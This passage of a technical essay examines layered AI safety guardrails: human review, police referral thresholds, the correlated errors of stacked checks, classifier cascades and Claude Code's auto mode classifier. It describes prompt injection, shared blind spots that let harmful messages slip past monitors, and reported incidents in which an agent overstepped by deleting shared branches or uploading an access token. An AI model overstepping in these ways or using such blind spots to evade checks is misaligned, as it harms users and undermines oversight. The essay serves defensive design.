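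i.AI and its partners tested the system in a randomised controlled trial. Their official summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and that an approved answer came back in about four minutes. Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls, and that the last figure, too, is what the advisers themselves reported. Stanford Law School gives the earlier response time as ten minutes and calls the change a 50% reduction, although going from ten minutes to four is a reduction of 60%.

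The 80% is an approval rate, although Stanford Law School also treats it as Caddy's accuracy. If supervisors sometimes approve wrong answers, as research on automation bias would predict, accuracy is lower. The trial's published results include no independent check of the approved drafts, so the supervisors' error rate is unknown. They did hold back or revise one draft in five, so they weren't approving everything. Trials like this can also underestimate a tool's benefit. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the organisation's head of evaluation admits that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test.

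Advisers at another charity similarly reviewed AI-drafted letters confirming what they had told clients. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that a tool drafted more than 500 letters in two pilots. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Unlike reviewers of an anonymous queue, these advisers had taken part in the conversations and could recognise a wrong detail from memory.

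Citizens Advice was short of supervisors before Caddy, and checking its drafts still takes up their time. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that when an audience member suggested the check was unnecessary, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended it as a crucial safeguard, but also said the charity planned to automate consistently correct answers. Stanford Law School reports two ideas for doing so: letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, and building a bank of vetted answers that need no further review.

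Caddy seems to be moving from approval of every response before release to review of escalated cases. It now serves more than 40 local offices, and i.AI says in *Building better frontline services* that it sends responses for human checks "when needed", where it originally sent every one. If about a fifth of drafts still need correcting, the quality of the released answers depends on how well something other than a supervisor can identify those drafts. Vetted answers also need an expiry date, because benefit rates, housing law and guidance on medicines change.

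### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

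On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI learned afterwards that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

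How the company reached its decision is in dispute, and no court has yet settled which account is right. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police and that management decided against it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, describes 30 complaints from people who were at the school, who allege that the investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. The province of British Columbia has also sued, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

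In either version of events, the automatic check flagged the right person eight months in advance, and people read what she had written. The failure came afterwards, when people applied a threshold. Reviewers have no numerical score to compare with a setting, but a standard such as "credible and imminent" is also a threshold that somebody chose. The conversation met the threshold for a ban but not the one for a referral. The ban did little, because the user opened another account and OpenAI no longer knew who she was.

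OpenAI has since lowered the second threshold. Its reviewers no longer need a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before they treat the risk as imminent, and O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months before her letter, which may mean before the attack. If so, rechecking recently banned accounts against the new criteria might have found this one in time. O'Leary does not say whether anyone did this. Any team that lowers a threshold for a severe harm should consider rechecking old cases, although this requires keeping disturbing conversations for longer than many users would like.

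A serious argument against referring many more people to the police is that most of them would have harmed nobody. Violent talk is common in fiction, in anger and in private distress, and it rarely precedes an attack. Suppose that reviewers see violent conversations from 10,000 users, 10 of whom will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise 8 of the 10 and wrongly refer 5% of the others, they will send the police to about 500 harmless people. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, wrong referrals would still far outnumber correct ones. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling anyone, including a chatbot,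 what they are thinking.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. As evidence of success, OpenAI linked to news reports, including one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies, so the question of how much of a conversation a reviewer sees also applies to the police.

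OpenAI makes far more reports about child sexual exploitation than about violence. It sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Much of that material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer only has to recognise it, whereas a referral for violence requires predicting what somebody will do next.

There are possible responses between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI can already notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if the family has linked their accounts, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Neither would necessarily have helped in Tumbler Ridge. But a reviewer who can only do little or send armed officers will need to be very sure before sending them, and intermediate options let the reviewer act with less certainty.

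### What the work does to reviewers

In the example with 61 reviewers, each reads about 180 messages a day, of which about 16 are harmful. Over a year of 220 working days, each reviewer reads more than 3,400 messages about overdoses, poisoning and self-harm. A bigger team reduces this number. A better guard model filters out more of the harmless messages that used to come between the harmful ones, so a larger proportion of what reviewers read is disturbing.

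*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 213 people who moderate online content. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. Supportive colleagues and hearing that the work mattered weakened the link. A survey taken at one point in time can't prove that the material caused the symptoms, and it would have missed moderators who had already left because of the strain.

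Text can distress reviewers, as images can. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about child abuse, torture and suicide to train a filter for OpenAI. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. One man described recurring visions after reading a passage about the abuse of a child. Sama ended the contract eight months early.

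Managers can set a daily limit on the worst categories, rotate people between queues, and let anyone decline a case without explaining why. Blurring images or removing their colour makes them easier to bear, but there is no real equivalent for text, which reviewers have to read to judge. A two-minute target makes the strain worse if staff must meet it on every case, so it should serve only as an average for planning. Reviewers who change queues every week also take longer to learn what real planning looks like.

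Responsibility for decisions also puts a strain on reviewers. According to Bond, Kwon said that OpenAI's investigators know that on any working day they may have to make a decision that will stay with them for good. A written standard and a second reader for the most serious cases let investigators share that responsibility with colleagues and whoever set the threshold, whereas a vague standard leaves each of them to bear it alone.

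## Combining the layers

OpenAI's reviewers saw the Tumbler Ridge account only because an automatic check had flagged it first. Most deployments chain several checks in this way, and the chain's error rates can be very different from those of each check. The chain's error rates depend on whether one check can block a message alone or a second check must also flag it, and on whether the checks err on the same messages.

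### Any check may block, or several must agree

Suppose the medicines assistant has a keyword filter that misses 30% of harmful messages, a guard model for questions that misses 20%, and a guard model for answers that misses 10%. If any of them may block, a harmful message gets through only when all three miss it. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely, the rates multiply:

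0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

False alarms accumulate across checks. If each of three checks independently flags 2% of harmless messages, a harmless message passes all three with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%. The assistant therefore blocks 5.9% of harmless messages, almost three times as many as one check would.

Requiring stages to agree, as when reviewers must confirm an automatic check's flags, instead lowers both recall and the false alarm rate. If two stages must both flag a message, recalls of 95% and 90% multiply to 85.5%, while false alarm rates of 8% and 5% multiply to 0.4%. A cascade also requires agreement, because it blocks a message only if a check that needs few resources flags it and a more demanding check confirms the flag. A system can also take a vote, for instance by blocking a message when at least two of three checks flag it.

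For 1,000,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the results are:

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three checks may block | 994 | 58,749 | 1.7% |
| Two of the three checks must agree | 902 | 1,183 | 43% |
| Both stages of the cascade must agree | 855 | 3,996 | 18% |

The best of the three checks alone would catch 900 harmful messages with 19,980 false alarms, so the vote matches that check's recall and removes most of the false alarms. As with thresholds, the assistant can combine the checks differently for different actions. It could give the poison centre's number when any one check flags a message, but should probably withhold an answer only when checks agree.

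All these figures assume that the checks make errors independently. If they don't, the false alarm rate when any check can block a message lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, here between 2% and 6%. It is 2% if all three checks flag the same harmless messages. This overlap means fewer harmless messages are blocked, but if the checks also tend to miss the same harmful messages, more of those get through.

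### A blind spot common to every layer

Eslamimehr (2026) shows in *SAGE* that the joint miss rate of several checks is at most the smallest single miss rate, however the checks depend on one another. This is because a message that gets past all of them also gets past the best one. For the three checks above, this guarantees only a joint miss rate of at most 10%, whereas independence would give 0.6%.

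Eslamimehr also covers the case in which a common cause defeats every check at once. If γ is the share of harmful messages affected by it, and the checks miss shares ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ of the others independently, then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂ε₃.

Suppose 5% of harmful messages use a new slang name for a drug, which is on no list and in no guard model's training data. With the same three checks, the joint miss rate is 5% + 95% × 0.6%, or 5.6%. A fourth check that misses 10% of the other messages lowers it to 5.1%, and further checks cannot bring it below 5%. Adding the slang name to the keyword list would lower the miss rate more than adding a dozen guard models.

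Safety engineers often explain layered protection with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to describe accidents. Each layer is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) apply the model to AI agents in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*. They classify guardrails by the quality each protects, such as privacy, the stage at which it acts, and the object it inspects, such as a plan or a tool. Their scheme helps a designer notice an unprotected stage, but it can't measure how much two layers overlap. The model can also mislead because it suggests that weaknesses occur at random, when two guard models built on the same language model may have similar ones.

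Particle physics laboratories have the same problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. Barriers are less likely to fail together if they measure different quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For guardrails, this favours combining a pattern filter with a guard model, or a check on the question with a check of the answer against a leaflet. Two checks can also fail together because they share something outside the models, such as a program that prepares their text or a cloud provider that runs them. Even a fully independent barrier is of little use if it acts too late, as a review of yesterday's logs would for the toddler's parent.

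### How much language models' errors overlap

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between checks on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, of which 560 were labeled "block". One check was a set of 174 regular expressions, and the others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
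|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the language model failed almost independently. The second language model only halved the first one's misses, although independence would have removed nine-tenths of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

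joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For Yang's two language models, ρ works out at about 0.43.

The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on some of the same cases. On a collection from outside their field, they missed 52.9%. The test also included no attempts to evade the checks, and a person who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang could not tell how much of the overlap in the language models' misses came from similarities between the models and how much from cases that are hard for any checker.

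A check's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to what it added to the system. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the language models, taken together, already caught all the cases it added. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but it caught a few that groups of three language models missed. A buyer should therefore test a new check on the messages that the existing system misses.

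Larger panels run into the same limit. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is also the task of a support check. Kohli estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independence predicts fewer than one such item. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which they disagreed, so some of those 51 answers may be defensible.

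Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can underestimate how often all of them do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. A vote, router or cascade that picks one of the models' answers can't be right when they are all wrong, so none could exceed 94.8% accuracy on these problems. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

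A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Upgrading every check to the newest model could therefore make each check miss less, while making the remaining misses more similar across checks.

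### Jev and the grey zone

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a grey zone with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. Of their 970 prompts, 720 were labelled harmful and 250 were harmless but chosen to sound alarming. The model behind the guardrail was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

The researchers compared three set-ups. The first had no filter, and the second blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The third, the grey-zone version, let prompts below 0.3 through and blocked those at 0.9 or more. For prompts in between, Qwen wrote an answer, which was blocked if Jev scored it at 0.5 or more. The table also includes the grey-zone version without the review of answers, and two versions with thresholds that the researchers adjusted afterwards.

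| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing answer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Grey zone from 0.3 to 0.9, no review | 6.5% | 1.6% | None |
| Grey zone from 0.3 to 0.9, with review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| One threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Grey zone from 0.6 to 0.8, with review at 0.45 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

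The filter clearly helped, but the grey zone's benefit is much less certain. Compared with the 0.5 threshold, the grey zone refused 17 fewer harmless prompts and answered 23 more harmful ones. If answering a harmful prompt is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the grey zone is worthwhile only when fewer than about 4% of prompts are harmful. Most live traffic is well below that, but the owners could do better by raising the single threshold to 0.765, which refused the same share of harmless prompts as the original grey zone, answered fewer harmful ones, and needed no second check.

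Reviewing the answers did little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Jev blocked 7 of the 36 answers it reviewed to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of the 43 it reviewed to harmless prompts (14%). One likely reason is that Jev received the answer without the question.

Individual prompts show both effects. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the single threshold blocked it. The grey-zone version released the answer, which scored only 0.03. A question about staging a massacre for a television show scored 0.41 and passed the single threshold, but the review blocked the answer, which scored 0.64. The medicines assistant gets many questions like the first, and a curt refusal would be a poor response to someone asking what suicide is.

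The adjusted grey zone, from 0.6 to 0.8, had the best balance in the table, but the researchers chose its thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure it. They also ran a test in which they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and measured the results on the rest. The best grey zone on the first 60% had zero width, so no answers went to review, and the single-threshold and grey-zone versions both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones. This was only one split, with about 100 harmless prompts in the test part, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from a grey zone.

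"Answered" also means only that the software detected no refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 harmful and 6 safe. A larger model with more safety training would refuse more harmful prompts by itself, leaving fewer for the filter to catch, but any harmful answers it gave might be more useful to the person asking.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

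Anthropic has tested a cascade on production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained earlier classifiers on synthetic examples generated from what it calls a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

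The first stage is a linear probe. As Claude writes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

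If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier also assesses the user's message and Claude's reply. The system then combines the two logits, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. On past attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores and a classifier's were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. This probably explains why the combination worked better than either alone, and it fits the advice from particle physics to measure different quantities.

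In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked exchanges by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused over a hundred times as many as the whole system flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable in the first stage because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them.

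A layered system saves computation by escalating only a small share of traffic to the stronger classifier. Suppose one run of that classifier takes 1 unit of computation. In an earlier two-stage version, a smaller classifier that used about a third of a unit checked everything and escalated about 10%, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. With a probe that uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5%, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth as much, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a fortyfold reduction compared with running one large classifier on everything, but part of that came from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

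The improvement in false alarms depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system. But the paper lists 0.073% for the previous-generation system used for comparison and 0.036% for the two-stage version without a probe, so the final system flagged more traffic than that version did. The system also ran in shadow deployment (log-only mode) that month. Neither account includes the number of flagged queries that were harmful, so the precision is unknown.

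The company's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one serious vulnerability. But determined testers have defeated staged safeguards, including the earlier two-stage version.

### SafeChat and Airbnb's support agent

DoorDash uses a cascade called SafeChat to screen messages between customers and delivery workers. The design would also suit a chat assistant. It began with three layers, which Pereira (2025) describes in *SafeChat*. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one scored the few that still looked unsafe. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples and used them to train its own small model, which replaced the first two layers.

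In a 2025 account, Pereira says that the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone. In a talk posted in August 2026, Pereira says that "less than 10%" go on to the language model. At the talk's figure of 4 million messages a day, 0.2% would be 8,000 calls to the language model and 10% would be 400,000. The two statements are compatible, but the difference matters to anyone using SafeChat to estimate a budget.

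The language model scores each message for several kinds of abuse, and the response depends on severity. DoorDash masks swear words, blocks insults, and blocks threats while offering the recipient a free cancellation. Human agents review severe or repeated offences. The company reports a 50% fall in low- and medium-severity incidents since launch. This measure is more useful than a classifier's accuracy, but it only compares incidents before and after launch, so other changes at DoorDash could have contributed to the fall.

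SafeChat also shows the main weakness of a cascade. Its small model cleared some abusive messages that used abbreviations, so the language model, which might have recognized them, never received them. Later stages can't catch messages that the first stage clears, so a cascade's recall is never higher than that of its first stage. DoorDash learned of these misses from its safety staff and retrained the small model.

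Airbnb has published less about its customer support agent, which can also act on accounts. *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes a program that first cleans up disguised or encoded text. Trained classifiers then check both the user's message and the agent's draft reply. The system also takes repeated offences into account, and removes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they can't influence later replies. Shadow runs showed that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. When a new kind of attack appears, Airbnb can respond at once with a pattern filter, then write a prompt for a language model, and later train a classifier. The summary gives no error rates.

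### Cheapest first, in parallel or while the answer streams

Running the cheapest check first saves money only if that check can exempt messages from later checks. If each check can only block a message or pass it on, the expensive check runs on nearly everything regardless of order, because most traffic is harmless. DoorDash and Anthropic save money because their first stages exempt most messages from further checks, but later checks then can't catch harmful messages that the first stage wrongly exempts.

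When one layer is a language model, it usually accounts for most of the delay. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested a four-layer system and measured about 966 milliseconds for the language model and 18 for the other three layers together. Several language-model calls in a row can take much longer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, with its default settings, to a model that classifies security logs. The share of malicious inputs caught rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm, but the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because accepted inputs required three calls in sequence.

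Checks that don't need each other's results can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. An input check can also run while the model writes its answer. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the answer 2 seconds, the user waits 2 seconds instead of 2.3. The company wastes the computation on any answer it then blocks, but that waste is small if it blocks 1% of messages. Running a compute-heavy check in parallel with a lighter one means running it on every message, whereas a cascade would run it on only some. If the model can call tools, the system must not let it send a message or change a record before the check has finished.

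Many assistants also stream their answers, displaying words as the model writes them. Anthropic's probe scores the text throughout and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. However, the user may have read the important part before a check stops the answer. In an answer about the toddler's tablets, a dangerous number could be a single token. The medicines assistant could instead hold back each sentence until it passes the output check, which delays the text slightly. It can still display the poison centre's phone number immediately, because that text needs no check.

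### When a check is down

A system fails open if it lets messages through when a check is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks them. Suppose the assistant's three checks are each down 0.1% of the time, independently. At least one check is then down for about 4.3 minutes a day. If traffic is even and the assistant fails closed, it blocks about 3,000 messages a day during these outages, of which about 3 are harmful. If it fails open, the remaining checks still screen those 3.

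If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, failing open does less harm during short, random outages. This assumes that the mix of messages stays the same, which stops being true once people who want to misuse the assistant notice an outage. A fallback is often better than failing open or failing closed. DoorDash switches to a slower outside vendor when the servers running its small model fail. The medicines assistant could give a fixed reply with the poison centre's number and a link to the official leaflet, and keep answering questions about opening hours.

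Some failures produce no error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested reasoning models as monitors with tight limits on output length. Hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, and a model that uses up its tokens before answering returns an empty reply. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, and software that substitutes a default score for an empty reply would have hidden the failure. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed a limit of about 46 tokens to give valid scores for half of a set of simple harmless messages, and about 117 tokens to do the same for a set of harmful ones. The harmful messages were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the cause. Either way, a limit that works in a quick test on harmless messages may be too low for harmful ones. Leong recommends treating empty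 replies as failures. A team can also send a known harmful message every few minutes and raise an alarm if no check flags it.

### What to tell the user

A user whose question gets no answer needs to know whether to rephrase it, wait or seek help elsewhere. A message such as "I can't give a number of tablets here; call the poison centre now" is much more useful than a general error message. During an outage, the assistant should say that it temporarily can't answer, because a parent who believes the question broke a rule may waste time rewording it. The message doesn't need to include the score or name the check, since those details would mainly help someone trying to bypass the checks.

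If the system removes blocked messages from the history, as Airbnb's does, the model can't explain the block afterwards. A user who asks "Why didn't you answer that?" could get a confused reply. The software therefore has to display the explanation itself and give the user a way to report a mistake.

### Testing the assembled system

Error rates for separate checks don't reliably predict how the whole system behaves, even after correcting for correlation, because one check can change what the next one receives. If an input filter in the medicines assistant replaces "my two-year-old" with a neutral privacy tag, the output check may treat an adult dose as correct, even though both checks passed their own tests.

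Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions with measurements for seven safeguards around an older open model. The rates for the separate safeguards implied that the full system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Wherever the test was precise enough to detect a difference, the predictions also understated how many attacks would succeed. Setting each adjustable filter to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions did not prevent the full system from refusing too many harmless prompts.

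A test of the whole system also has to be large enough. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* reports that its four layers stopped 96% of malicious samples and 16% of harmless ones. With 50 harmless samples, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 7% to 29%. The language model blocked all of the stopped samples, so the test provides no evidence about what the other layers would catch. DoorDash's teams typically test a new pipeline on about 1,000 past examples, because people label carelessly when they have more to label. A random sample of that size contains few unsafe messages, so a team should add known difficult cases and report the results on those separately.

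Before running the test, the team needs to decide how to count escalations. Yang's checks could return "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss. Each time, counting it as a catch favoured the check that deferred more often. A fair test follows escalated cases to their final outcome and includes the reviewers' errors. It should also record which model version responded to each call. In Yang's study, a provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those the change was visible only in a field in the record of each call.

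### Evidence without a guarantee

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) object in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that the assurances of layered guardrails are "primarily empirical". Such systems reduce harm in tests, but their builders rarely prove that any behaviour is impossible. In robotics, engineers can define a set of safe states, such as positions at least a metre from a person, and prove under stated assumptions that a controller will keep the robot within it. A separate safety controller takes over if the main one is about to move the robot out of that set.

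The objection is correct, and adding layers doesn't answer it. Eslamimehr's formulas are proven, but γ and the miss rates that go into them have to come from tests. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, showing that the combined miss rate is below 0.6% takes 500 harmful test messages with no misses. Multiplying three separately measured miss rates gives the same figure with far less labelling, but it assumes that the layers' misses are independent, which the test should establish. Even a result of no misses in 500 applies only to messages like those in the test, and people who want to get past a guardrail will look for different ones.

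Methods from robotics can't simply supply the missing safety guarantee, because nobody can define a safe conversation as precisely as a safe distance. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their framework, in which a second model observes a conversation and intervenes when it drifts, gives no absolute formal guarantee. Its advantage is that it checks how a whole conversation develops, while many guardrails judge one message at a time.

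Narrower guarantees are possible for rules that depend only on the form of the text. The owners of the medicines assistant could add a final program that, whenever a question contains the word "toddler", replaces any answer containing a digit with the poison centre's message. If the program runs on every answer and works as written, no answer to such a question will contain any digits except those in the centre's phone number. An answer could still say "half the packet", and preventing that depends on the guard models and their measured error rates.

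## Guardrails on actions taken with tools

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm by acting itself. Suppose the medicines assistant can also cancel repeat prescriptions, order refills and message the on-call pharmacist. A patient types "cancel my old prescription", and the assistant cancels the one with the earliest date, which is for epilepsy tablets she still needs. A harm filter would pass both the request and the command because neither contains anything alarming, and she would later run out of her tablets.

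Some effects of tool actions are permanent. A pharmacy can reinstate a cancelled prescription if somebody notices in time, but nobody can take back a message that has disclosed a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

A guardrail on tool actions also has to check whether the user authorised each step. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, presents each of its 50 scenarios in four authorisation contexts. A check that receives only the operation must return the same verdict in all four, so it will be wrong in at least one whenever the right verdict depends on who asked for what.

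### How agents overstep

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In other incidents, it uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to run database changes on a live system. Each time, Claude was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

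An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for its own. Instructions hidden in a file or web page (a prompt injection) can mislead it. A model could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice. Blocking the action is a defence against all three and against overeager behaviour, though the latter is especially hard to detect because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

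### The layers of auto mode

Auto mode, whose classifier caught far more planted commands than the human testers did, began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). An action goes through up to five steps:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, such as file search. They also let through commands the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would allow almost any code.
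2. Edits to files inside the project run without a check, on the grounds that the user can review and reverse them with version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that answers yes or no in a single token. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the same classifier goes over the same material again and reasons before it decides.
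5. If it still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides.

The fifth step requires a person who can answer. In March, Claude Code ended unattended sessions that reached either limit. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now says that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, so a long overnight job may have no human check.

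The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes the output because it may contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans tool output and warns Claude about suspicious text. Without this context, the classifier often can't determine what a command refers to. If Claude tries to cancel job 4819, for example, the classifier's input may not show whose job that is.

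Delegation can also make an action look authorised when it isn't. When Claude hands part of a task to a second agent, Claude's instructions appear where a user's normally would. Auto mode therefore compares the task with the user's original request before the second agent starts, while that request is still available.

### What an organisation can edit

Most of the classifier's prompt is fixed, but it has slots where organisations can write three kinds of rule in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how these rules interact.

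**The trusted environment** lists the repositories, storage and internal services that count as inside the organisation. By default, it contains only the current project and its configured remote repositories. If a company doesn't add its own servers, auto mode will block routine work on them as a possible leak.

**Block rules** are either soft or hard. A soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing (overwriting a project's shared history), does not apply if the user specifically asks for that action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. A hard rule, such as the one against sending data to outsiders, applies whatever the user says.

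**Exceptions** cancel soft rules for cases the organisation considers harmless. It might allow deployments to a test system that resets every night.

An administrator who writes a new list of soft rules but forgets the marker that keeps the defaults will delete every built-in soft rule, including the one against force-pushing. An individual developer can also add an exception that overrides the organisation's soft rule. Auto mode ignores any lists of rules or exceptions stored in the project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who shared a project could include permission for whatever they wanted Claude to do.

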